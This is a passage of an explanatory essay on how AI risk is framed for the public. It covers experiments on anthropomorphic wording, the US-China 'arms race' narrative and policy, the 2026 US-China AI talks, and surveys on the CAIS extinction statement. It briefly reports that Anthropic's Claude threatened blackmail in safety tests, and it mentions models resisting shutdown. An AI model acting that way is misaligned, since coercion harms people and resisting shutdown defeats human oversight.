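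Hou and colleagues measured 13 outcomes, including who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether AI will replace doctors and teachers, and whether people could lose control of it. They analysed the results with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the results are under one hypothesis than under another. Here the two hypotheses are that the wording has no effect and that it has some. They treat a Bayes factor above 3 as moderate evidence and above 10 as strong.

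With both technologies combined, there was moderate evidence that the wording had no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes, and the result for the other, whether AI will match human teachers, was inconclusive. The Bayes factor in favor of no effect was about 7 for loss of control, and between 6 and 8 for the blame people put on users, developers and the AI itself. So presenting AI as a tool didn't noticeably make people hold its users or makers more responsible, although the descriptive meaning of "tool" suggests it would.

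The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a Bayes factor depends on how large the researchers expect any effect to be. For the questions on five-point scales, Hou and colleagues assumed effects of around half a point, which is larger than any average change the doomsday packet produced. Of their 26 comparisons for individual technologies, 17 favoured no effect. When they halved the assumed effects, only 5 did, by a count of their published figures. The study is therefore good evidence against a large effect of wording, but much weaker evidence against a small one.

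| What people read | Readers | Loss of control, before and after | Change in faith in safety testing | Change in view of AI's social impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like wording | 175 | 3.17, 2.88 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| Language models, plain wording | 162 | 3.23, 2.81 | +0.27 | +0.13 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | 191 | 3.19, 2.44 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| Recommendation systems, plain wording | 190 | 3.18, 2.49 | +0.13 | +0.05 |
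| Doomsday packet | 97 | 3.21, 3.07 | −0.32 | −0.40 |

Readers of the doomsday packet came to see AI's effect on society less positively (with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and lost some confidence in safety testing (with a Bayes factor of 37). They did not change their minds about whether AI would replace human workers.

The reported effect of the doomsday packet on concern about loss of control is inconclusive, partly because the questions changed after the reading. Before reading, people judged fairly mild statements, such as that AI can influence people's opinions. Afterwards they judged more alarming ones, such as that people may be unable to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell in every group, probably because the second set was harder to agree with. It fell least among doomsday readers, who ended about 0.6 points above those who had read about recommendation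 systems and 0.2 above those who had read about language models. The 0.6-point gap is unlikely to be chance, so the packet may well have raised concern about losing control, though Hou and colleagues don't report a test of that comparison.

The table also shows that the choice of technology mattered more than the choice of verbs. People who read about language models were afterwards almost 0.4 points more worried about loss of control than those who read about recommendation systems. Within each technology, readers of the two versions differed by less than 0.1 points. Both versions of the language model articles included one about how nobody fully understands these systems.

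Hou and colleagues also had participants describe a picture of a chatbot conversation before and after reading, to test whether they picked up human-like language from the text. They report "strong" evidence that those who read the doomsday text did, but the Bayes factor of 2.7 is inconclusive by their own standard.

### Does human-like wording make people afraid?

These results give little support to the belief that human-like wording inflates fear by itself. In Cheng and colleagues' survey, such wording was associated with slightly more trust, and in Hou and colleagues' experiment, changing it made no detectable difference to concern. The FrameWorks interviews don't contradict this, because the people who were reassured had read an explicit statement that AI lacks awareness. People seem to respond more to a text's claims about AI than to its choice of verbs.

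Still, a single session can't show what effect years of headlines about machines that "think" and "want" might have. Almost nine in ten of Hou and colleagues' participants had already used a chatbot, so they had their own experience to set against a few pages of carefully chosen verbs. The neutral articles also left little room for human-like wording to alarm readers. "The model decides which film to recommend" isn't frightening in any wording, whereas "the model decides to resist shutdown" might be. Hou and colleagues did not test a version of the doomsday packet without human-like verbs, so it is still unknown whether such verbs make a warning more alarming.

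Such a version would be hard to write honestly. In the blackmail tests, Anthropic's model Claude threatened to expose an executive's affair. Under the editing rules for the other articles, that sentence might become "Claude was used to blackmail an executive", which is false, because nobody had used Claude for blackmail.

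## The arms race

Calling AI a genie or a parrot describes the technology, whereas calling its development an arms race describes the countries that build it, usually the United States and China. Some people who use the phrase "arms race" mean that their own country must win. Others mean that no country can win, because each side's haste makes an accident or a war more likely. The historian Yuval Noah Harari used the phrase in the second sense at Davos in January 2020, and Axios' *How AI, surveillance and biometrics could converge in a tech arms race* (2020) quotes his warning that "if we enter an arms race, then the arms race logic takes over". The World Economic Forum's *Here's what you need to know about the new AI 'arms race'* (2021) says more bluntly, "There are no winners in an arms race, only those who outgrow it."

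Some invented numbers show what the two groups disagree about. Suppose two countries can each develop AI carefully or fast. If both make the same choice, neither pulls ahead and each gains 5. If only one goes fast, it gains 8 and the other gains 2. But each country that goes fast adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing.

Going fast against a careful rival is then worth 8 × 0.9 = 7.2, and being careful is worth 5. Going fast against a fast rival is worth 5 × 0.8 = 4, and being careful is worth 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. Each country does better by going fast whatever the other does, so both end up with 4 when they could have had 5 if both had been careful. If going fast adds 40 percentage points of risk instead of 10, it is worth 4.8 against a careful rival and 1.0 against a fast one, while being careful is worth 5 and 1.2. Each country then does better by being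 careful, even if its rival isn't.

At the lower risk, the two countries need an agreement they can enforce, because each will be tempted to break it, while at the higher risk they only need to be convinced of the danger. But the example leaves out who the rival is, which matters most to many Americans who want to win. If falling behind China would be a catastrophe for the United States, rather than a drop from 5 to 2, and it expected China to race, it would do better to race too, even at the higher risk.

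### How the phrase spread

In the best-known early use of the phrase, Stuart Russell, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and many AI researchers warned in a 2015 open letter from the Future of Life Institute that "starting a military AI arms race is a bad idea". In 2018 the policy analysts Remco Zwetsloot, Helen Toner and Jeffrey Ding wrote that a Google search for "AI arms race" had returned fewer than 300 results before 2016 and now returned more than 50,000.

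Much of the change came in 2017. That July, China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. In September, Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever leads in AI will become the ruler of the world. American defence contractors and technology companies soon compared the contest to the space race.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* investigates who promoted the idea of an AI race and which policies they wanted. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, discloses that its main funder is the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which also funds the centre where the article's author is a resident journalist. The foundation also funded two of the think tanks that, according to the article, helped shape President Biden's policy on China. The article draws on a forthcoming paper that its author wrote with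 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has called the race a "dangerous fiction", so it argues for a position as well as reporting facts, but most of the statements it collects are on the public record.

| Year | Who invoked competition with China | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman of OpenAI, to US intelligence officials | Billions in government funding |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, to the Senate | Fewer restrictions on innovation in areas such as facial recognition |
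| 2021 | The National Security Commission on AI | More research money, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending, tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment |
| 2022 | The Biden administration | Controls on exports of advanced chips to China |
| 2024 | Opponents of California's SB 1047 | No compulsory safety testing of powerful models |
| 2025 | OpenAI, advising the Trump administration | Faster data centre construction, more government use of AI, looser copyright rules |
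| 2025 | The Trump administration's AI Action Plan | Less regulation, wider adoption of American technology |

Altman told the officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work). One official later concluded that this was just "a sales pitch". Eric Schmidt, formerly the head of Google, chaired the 2021 commission, which Congress had set up, and other industry insiders served on it. The commission warned in its final report that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". Palantir and Scale AI, two companies that pressed for more military spending on AI to counter China, won large Pentagon contracts in these years.

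Some of the policies in the table contradict each other. Under Biden, influential officials and advisers believed that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whichever country built it first would gain a lasting advantage. To them, winning meant keeping advanced chips out of China. Several of President Trump's advisers doubt that AGI is close. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that the United States would win if the world ran on American technology, which is a reason to sell chips abroad. The AI company Anthropic has asked for stricter export controls so that America can win, and the chipmaker Nvidia has asked for looser ones for the same reason. A voter can therefore agree that America must win the AI race and still take either side on chip exports, the main policy question.

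Opponents of regulation used the arms race framing against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their legislators and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, so it is unclear whether the argument about China made any difference.

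In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones, on the day Trump took office and revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety. The next day Alexandr Wang, the head of Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Sacks said R1 proved Trump right to revoke the order, because Biden had held back American companies without asking whether China would do the same. The Action Plan, published that summer, begins by stating that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI.

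### The case for staying ahead

People who want America to win the AI race often have a financial interest in saying so, but that doesn't make them wrong. Altman argued in 2024 that if China's government took the lead, it would spy on its own citizens in new ways, build more advanced cyberweapons and force companies to hand over user data. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that China could surpass the United States "economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first. He wants a group of democracies to scale up AI quickly, restrict rivals' access to chips, and then offer authoritarian countries a share of the benefits in return for political reform. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that some authoritarian governments had already used stolen AI for surveillance, propaganda and military purposes.

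Some of these dangers depend more than others on who is ahead. A government can spy on its own citizens with AI that is a year out of date. Being ahead matters more in cyberattacks, where the side with the better model may find weaknesses before the other side can repair them. It would matter most if AI could do the work of AI researchers, because a lead of a few months might then grow instead of shrinking.

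*The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) objects to the slogan while agreeing that AI is too powerful to let a rival have the advantage. Grace Werner also concedes that rivalry with China is about the only argument that wins money from both American parties. But Chinese leaders hear it too, and Werner argues that a campaign to stay ahead could create the rival its supporters warn about. If American companies keep announcing that the loser will be permanently subordinate, Beijing has reason to spend more, steal the winner's models or, at worst, move against Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips are made.

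### Is China in the same race?

Transformer mainly objects that American politicians have mistaken China's aims. China's national AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread AI through industry, partly to cope with an ageing population, and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan published in March 2026 mentions only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. China's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, much as Narayanan and Kapoor do when they call it normal technology. The government also hasn't gathered the country's computing power in one place, a step Transformer considers necessary for any serious state-led attempt at AGI.

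This is good evidence that Beijing was not racing to build superintelligence when it wrote those plans. It can't rule out a secret project or a change of mind, and the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, say they want to build AGI. It also doesn't show that China is indifferent to who leads. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media said that Washington wanted talks on AI because it feared Beijing was getting ahead in the global race. As evidence, they cited partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the developing world. Such partnerships suggest a contest over whose technology other countries use, which is closer to Sacks's idea of the race than to Biden's.

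The nuclear arms race is a warning against misjudging how far ahead a rival is. Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl, who study existential risk and nuclear policy, argued in 2022 that the United States built up its arsenal largely because it sincerely but wrongly believed first that Nazi Germany was ahead and then that the Soviet Union was.

### Mutually assured deregulation

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, asks whether a country in an AI race would gain by dropping its safety rules, leaving aside whether there is a race. He uses the name "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that it would, and argues that this belief rests on three assumptions: that speed produces a lasting lead, that regulation slows companies down a lot, and that the lead makes a country safer on balance.

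Abiri argues that a lead wouldn't last, because the measured gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. If rivals catch up that quickly, he argues, it makes no sense to give up lasting protection for a brief advantage. But someone who wants to win the race could conclude from the same figures that the United States must not delay. The two sides disagree about how much a few months' lead matters, which depends largely on whether AI will soon speed up its own development.

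His evidence that regulation does little harm to competitiveness comes largely from environmental law, where a review of the research found generally small effects. It is uncertain how far this applies to AI. Requiring companies to publish a safety plan would hardly slow them, but delaying each new model by three months could use up much of a lead of only a few months.

Abiri is more convincing on the last assumption. A company that skips safety work to beat China may release a model that helps terrorists make a biological weapon, which they could use against Americans. Some of the protections he has in mind, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, would barely slow an AI laboratory. His claim that racing "guarantees" the release of systems nobody can control goes beyond his evidence.

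The paper's title plays on "mutually assured destruction", the doctrine that neither nuclear power can attack the other without being destroyed itself. Abiri concludes that the only way to win is "not to play". Like the signatories of the 2015 letter, he uses the imagery of an arms race to argue against racing.

### Racial overtones

*Yellow Techno-Peril*, a peer-reviewed article by the Cambridge researcher Kerry McInerney, argues that American talk of an AI arms race revives old racist fears of being overrun by China. Some of this talk presents the race as a clash between two opposed civilisations, East and West. That makes cooperation seem pointless, because it attributes the conflict to what each people essentially is rather than to policies that governments could negotiate. McInerney also compares recent coverage with the American panic over Japan's car industry in the 1980s.

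This kind of language can hurt people who have no part in the contest. In 1982, when many Americans blamed Japan for the loss of car industry jobs, two white autoworkers in Detroit beat Vincent Chin, a Chinese American, to death. Between 2018 and 2022, the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a program to find Chinese spies in American research. Critics accused it of racial profiling.

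McInerney collected news reports through daily alerts for phrases such as "AI arms race" and picked out the relevant ones, so the article shows that such language exists and how it works, but not how common it is. Examples are easy to find, though. *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense* (Povolny, 2025) quotes Palantir's chief technology officer telling Wall Street analysts that "we are at war with China". McInerney's criticism leaves open whether a Chinese lead would be dangerous, but it gives people who believe so a reason to name the government or company they are worried about, rather than "the Chinese".

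### The talks of 2026

In 2026 the US and Chinese governments began to negotiate over AI while continuing to compete. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on it during Trump's visit to China in May. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) calls it the first such dialogue under the Trump administration.

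Xi then visited Washington in late September. According to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs. By the end of the visit, they had agreed to hold regular talks and set up a channel for reporting incidents involving AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

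The United States and China used different names for the subject of their talks. According to the White House, the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the American title of the talks as the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's announcement of the agreement, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), calls the talks a dialogue on artificial intelligence.

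They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for AI to remain under human control. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced in an interview that both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. He also said that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The US Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips four days earlier.

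Bessent saw no conflict between the agreement and the competition, and there may be none. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union installed a hotline and signed arms treaties while still building weapons. But an agreement to keep a human involved in military decisions does nothing to slow the race to develop more powerful AI, which is what worries people who fear losing control of it. Governments would need a much more ambitious deal to control the pace of that development.

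### An experiment from 2018

The political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested messages about the race on the American public and reported the results in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of their report *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). The polling company YouGov interviewed 2,387 adults and selected 2,000 who matched the population on gender, age, race and education (*Appendix A*). Zhang and Dafoe registered their planned analysis in advance, which makes it harder to search for a striking result afterwards.

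Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning. The United States and China, the text went on, were investing billions of dollars in AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations, propaganda and military command. A control group of 510 people read nothing more. The others, in groups of about 500, each read one of three continuations:

- The "nationalism" article reported that some military and industry leaders wanted the government to invest much more in AI to stay ahead of China. It quoted a leaked memo by a senior National Security Council official, which compared China's efforts to the Manhattan Project.
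- The "war risks" article warned that the two countries might rush to deploy military AI that they didn't fully understand or couldn't control, and that this could cause a rapid escalation involving cyber and nuclear weapons. It quoted Elon Musk, who called national competition for AI superiority the most likely cause of a third world war.
- The "common humanity" article gave the same warning word for word but replaced Musk with Stephen Hawking. Hawking said that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation, but also that researchers could create AI "for the good of the world".

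Participants then rated their agreement with two policy statements, shown in random order, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this might worsen the arms race. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of a race, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. Cooperation could include joint research or common safety standards.

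The percentages below come from *Appendix B*. The average scores are recalculated from the same figures, using Zhang and Dafoe's method of giving anyone who answered "I don't know" the overall average.

| Article | Agree with military investment | Average score | Agree with cooperation | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 49% | 0.61 | 49% | 0.55 |
| Nationalism | 48% | 0.54 | 46% | 0.46 |
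| War risks | 46% | 0.45 | 50% | 0.61 |
| Common humanity | 50% | 0.60 | 51% | 0.60 |

People who read about the risk of war supported military investment less than the control group did, and this was the only result distinguishable from chance. None of the articles clearly changed support for cooperation. The call to stay ahead of China didn't raise support for investment, and average support was slightly lower among people who had read it.

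Zhang and Dafoe report that the war risks article reduced agreement with military investment "by 27%". A reader could easily take this to mean that 27 people in every 100 changed their minds, or that agreement fell by 27 percentage points. It fell by 3 points, from 49% to 46%. The 27% is the drop in the average score as a share of the control group's score:

(0.613 − 0.446) / 0.613 ≈ 0.27.

This percentage depends on how the researchers numbered the answers. If they had scored them from 1 to 5 instead of from −2 to 2, the same answers would have produced a drop from 3.613 to 3.446, or less than 5%. The article lowered the average by about a sixth of a point on a five-point scale, which is a clearer way to describe the effect. Most of the change was in how strongly people felt. The share who strongly agreed fell from 23% to 18%, and the share who disagreed rose from 14% to 20%.

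A rough calculation that ignores the survey weights gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.30 points for the drop, so the true effect could be very small. The study also made six comparisons with the control group. If they were independent, the chance that at least one would look significant by luck alone would be about one in four. The common humanity article was nearly identical to the war risks article but had almost no effect on support for investment. Musk's mention of a world war may explain the difference, since Hawking's words didn't blame rivalry between countries, but the war risks result may also have been partly luck.

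The experiment also can't measure the effect of the phrase "arms race", because all participants read it, including the control group, and both policy statements repeated it. It tested the effect of adding an emphasis on winning the race or on avoiding a war. Measuring the effect of the phrase would have required a group that read about American and Chinese AI without any mention of a race.

### Wanting both

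Most of Zhang and Dafoe's respondents didn't see investment and cooperation as alternatives, although a politician who says that America must win seems to be asking people to choose between competing and cooperating. The correlation between respondents' answers to the two statements was only −0.05, so knowing a person's view on one policy is almost no help in guessing their view on the other.

Many people must therefore have agreed with both statements. The report gives 29% as the share of cooperation's supporters who also wanted more military investment, but that looks like a mistake. About half of all respondents supported investment, and the two answers were only weakly related, so about half of cooperation's supporters should have supported it too. Among people with an opinion on both statements, the expected share agreeing with both is close to 29%.

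The correlation was −0.12 among people who had read the article on the risk of war and between −0.06 and −0.01 in the other groups (*Appendix C*). The article may have led a few more people to see a choice between the policies, but even in that group the relationship was very weak. Zhang and Dafoe suggest that campaigners who fear a race should explain that building up military AI could make China less willing to cooperate. Their article on the risk of war did not explain this.

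The race didn't seem especially urgent to people at the time. In another part of the survey, respondents rated how likely each of 13 AI problems was to affect many Americans within ten years and how important it was to manage. When the two ratings are multiplied, a US-China arms race is tied for eighth, well behind surveillance, data privacy, fake content online and cyberattacks.

These findings are dated, because Zhang and Dafoe surveyed people in 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT and the American chip controls. Musk has since founded an AI company and become a partisan figure, so a warning from him would probably affect readers differently today. Nobody seems to have published a newer experiment that tests "win the race" against "nobody wins". *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, includes an experiment on how people want regulation to be designed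 instead. It also finds that agreement that AI requires regulation is highest in China, Britain and the United States. This counts against the argument that Americans must do without rules because the Chinese will, although the Chinese public's wishes may have little influence on its government.

### How much Americans care about leading

The best recent evidence comes from a poll, not an experiment. Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults in late June 2026 for *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). It found that 43% considered it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, 34% considered it somewhat important, and 22% considered it not too important or not important at all.

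Leading in AI was extremely or very important to 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats, including people who lean towards each party, and to 50% of men and 36% of women. This fits with focus groups on AI in which conservative men expressed worry about China. The gap between age groups was wider, at 56% of people aged 65 and over and 26% of those under 30. A candidate who promises to win the AI race is therefore offering something that most young voters don't consider very important.

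American companies make the strongest AI models, and Bessent estimates that Chinese chips are many years behind. But when Pew asked which country was more advanced in AI, 36% said China and only 12% said the United States, while 18% thought they were about equal and 33% weren't sure. Even Republicans were more likely to name China (30%) than the United States (17%). The misperception isn't new. When Zhang and Dafoe asked half their sample to rate American AI research and the other half to rate Chinese research, 46% rated America's above average or the best in the world, and 53% said the same of China's.

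The public is therefore ready to believe politicians and companies that warn of falling behind, as it believed in the supposed Soviet missile lead. Correcting the mistake might make people less willing to give up safety rules for speed, or it might make them proud of the lead and keener to protect it. Pew didn't ask what people would sacrifice to stay ahead, so its survey can't show how many of the 43% would accept less safety testing.

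## Extinction, placed beside pandemics and nuclear war

People who talk about an AI arms race compare AI with nuclear weapons because countries compete over both. Others compare them because of how many people could die. Their central claim, that AI could cause human extinction, reached a mass audience much later than the stories about genies.

Stephen Hawking brought the extinction warning into the headlines in December 2014, when he told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He reasoned that a machine able to redesign itself would improve ever faster, while slow biological evolution holds people back. A few weeks earlier, Elon Musk had called AI "our biggest existential threat" in the talk where he also compared it to summoning a demon. Neither man was an AI researcher, so people in the field could dismiss them as outsiders.

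On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement. It called on the world to give priority to reducing the danger of human extinction from AI, "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, hundreds of other researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Unlike an open letter two months earlier, which had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, the statement asked for no particular policy, which made it easier to sign.

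Politicians soon took up the wording. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note in a review of academic writing on existential risk from AI that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the warning to the European Parliament that September. The grouping spread too. The Elders' *Existential threats* summarises a 2024 poll of 10,659 people in five countries about four dangers: climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI.

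Journalists also began asking experts how likely extinction was. This probability is often called "p(doom)", a term that started as half-joking jargon among AI researchers. Rethink Priorities cites estimates from 2023 that ran from 2% for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and 3% for the philosopher Will MacAskill to over 90% for Eliezer Yudkowsky. People with high estimates came to be called "doomers", an older slang term for those who expected oil shortages or climate change to end civilisation. The label suggests someone who has given up, so it poorly describes people who spend their careers trying to prevent the disaster.

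In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is superintelligence.

### What each wording commits a speaker to

Hawking's "could" commits him only to a possibility. Someone who signs the 2023 statement has to believe rather more, namely that the risk is large enough to deserve worldwide effort. But they needn't name a probability or a date, and they needn't think extinction likely. Suppose they put the chance at 5%. About eight billion people are alive, so the expected number of deaths is

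0.05 × 8,000,000,000 = 400 million,

which is more than ten times most estimates of the toll of Covid-19. A person can therefore think that AI will probably not kill everyone and still sign without exaggerating.

The standard way to calculate risk is to multiply the size of a loss by its probability, but Bareis and colleagues point out that this is hard to do for something as speculative as extinction from AI. If the chance is one in a million, the expected toll is 8,000 deaths, fewer than influenza causes in the United States in most years. There are no past cases from which to estimate the probability.

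Even the word "alongside" is vague. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* notes that some readers may take it to mean that AI matters as much as pandemics and nuclear war, while others may take it to mean that AI is in roughly the same class, or merely that it belongs somewhere on the list.

Yudkowsky and Soares chose a title with no such room in it. They don't predict that everyone will die, since they hope that governments will stop anyone from building superintelligence, but they do predict what happens if governments fail. The difference matters for p(doom). Leaving aside other ways in which AI might kill everyone,

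p(doom) = (chance that someone builds superintelligence) × (chance that everyone then dies).

Two people can both have a p(doom) of 20% for different reasons. One fully accepts the claim in the book title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* but expects a worldwide ban, so they put the chance that anyone builds superintelligence at 20% and the chance that it would then kill everyone at 100%. The other is sure that someone will build it but thinks the chance that it would kill everyone is only 20%. The first should spend their time campaigning for the ban, while the second might do better to work on making the system safe. People also disagree about what counts as "doom". Some count only extinction, while others include a future in which people survive without any power.

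The claims also differ in what would refute them. If a company built a superintelligence and everyone lived, the title would be wrong, but the 2023 statement could still have been right, because a real risk doesn't always lead to a disaster.

Inside the book, Yudkowsky and Soares limit their prediction to superintelligence built with something like current techniques and understanding. People who see only the cover can't know this. Some may take "it" to mean the next chatbot and decide that the prediction has failed when that chatbot is released and doesn't kill everyone.

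### What the comparison lends and where it fails

People already know that pandemics and nuclear war can kill millions, and few think of them as science fiction. By naming them, the signatories told the public how large a danger they meant. They also implied that governments have to act, since consumers can't protect themselves from a nuclear war by changing what they buy. Governments have acted on both dangers without waiting for proof that the worst would happen. The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges most countries to do without nuclear weapons and admit inspectors, and the International Health Regulations oblige them to report dangerous outbreaks.

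The obvious weakness is that AI has no Hiroshima and no 1918 influenza. Governments negotiated the nuclear treaties after they had seen what a bomb does to a city, and they made health rules after centuries of epidemics. People who warn about AI have to ask for similar measures on the strength of an argument. (None of the three dangers has a precedent for extinction, however. The signatories called pandemics and nuclear war "societal-scale" risks, which is a lower bar, and many experts doubt that either would kill everyone.)

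Unlike a pandemic, AI is also a product that people like. Nuclear technology is a closer match because reactors produce electricity, and the treaty allows reactors as long as inspectors can check for material that could go into bombs. Separating safe uses from dangerous ones is much harder with a general-purpose AI model, since the same model can write someone's emails and find flaws in a power company's software. Some supporters of AI treaties suggest tracking advanced chips instead, because they are difficult to make and necessary for training the largest models.

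A less obvious problem is that the comparison leaves out the most peculiar part of the danger, which is that an AI system, unlike a warhead, might act on its own. Someone who thinks of AI as a kind of bomb will want to keep it away from terrorists and hostile governments, but may not see why it would be dangerous in the hands of a careful company.

Fewer Americans name AI as a likely cause of human extinction than name nuclear war or a pandemic. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,128 Americans picked up to three things they thought "the most likely to cause human extinction". Nuclear war was chosen by 55%, climate change by 34%, a pandemic by 26%, an asteroid by 22%, and robots or AI by 16%. In 2023, according to Rethink Priorities (2024), the figures were 55% for nuclear war and about 17% for AI, so AI had not risen on the list after two years of warnings.

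### Who agreed in 2023

Rethink Priorities tested the statement on 2 and 3 June 2023, days after its publication. It surveyed 2,407 adults online and adjusted the answers to match the US population. It estimated that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement, 26% disagreed and 12% were neutral. When people were asked whether they supported the statement instead of whether they agreed with it, the estimates were 58% in favour and 22% against. Adults aged 18 to 24 were the most sceptical. That July, a YouGov poll of 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute found 70% agreement with the same words, so results vary with the sample and survey design even when the statement's wording doesn't change.

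Rethink Priorities warned that people who agree with the statement may still oppose the policies needed to make AI a comparable priority, and that people who disagree may support some of them. It also asked Americans for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The typical answer depends on the measure used. The mean was 26%, the estimated median was about 15%, and the most common answer was about 1%. An estimated 13% of Americans would say exactly zero.

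Worry about AI in daily life hardly changed after the statement came out. Between April and June, the share who worried "not at all" fell from 27% to 24%, and the share who worried "a fair amount" rose from 21% to 24%. There was no control group, so it is unclear whether the statement caused even these small changes.

Rethink Priorities asked a new sample about the statement to find out why people disagreed with it. In this sample, 31% disagreed, and Rethink Priorities sorted their explanations by theme. Some people gave more than one reason.

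| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of it, for example because it has no feelings | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no body | 0.6% |

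Of the 31% who disagreed, 23.4%, or about 7% of everyone surveyed, volunteered that AI would not cause extinction. More may have believed this without writing it down, but it was not the main complaint. Many objected to ranking AI with pandemics and nuclear war. "It's not nuclear war bad," one wrote. Others pointed to different priorities, especially climate change. Younger people who disagreed did this more often than older ones (43% versus 28%).

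Naming two rival problems more or less invites that objection. Rethink Priorities suggests that such comparisons might provoke a backlash, but also that people might reject the ranking and still conclude that AI is a serious danger. One reason it gives for keeping the comparison is that people might otherwise think the warning is about something like job losses. A survey experiment could settle this by showing half the sample the statement without the comparison, which is its last ten words.

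The "not yet" answers have held up worst. One person couldn't get Siri to take dictation reliably and concluded that the danger was far off. Another remembered writing a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and pointed out that everyone was still here 39 years later. That is a fair point about the forecasts of 1984, but it is little evidence about systems that didn't exist then. Several people saw no need to prepare for extinction from AI because AI couldn't cause it in 2023, but the same reasoning would rule out preparing for a pandemic before one started.

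### Before and after a talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Soares spoke about the book at Harvard University. He made his case for about 13 minutes. The Harvard physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments that colleagues had suggested, before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the opinions of the 89 attendees, out of about 180, who completed anonymous surveys both before and after the event.

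The main question was how likely people thought AI was to wipe out humanity or leave it in a state of "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that AI companies continued "largely unimpeded by external intervention". This assumption makes the question closer to the conditional claim in the book's title than to p(doom), which takes into account the chance that someone intervenes.

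People chose from seven ranges, and the median answer moved up one, from 40–60% to 60–80%. Kestin and Soares summarise this as a change from 50% to 70%. The mean, which better shows the size of the shift, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Agreement with the Center for AI Safety's statement rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement from 73% to 85%.

| How much people had heard about the topic before | People | Raised estimate | No change | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
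|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

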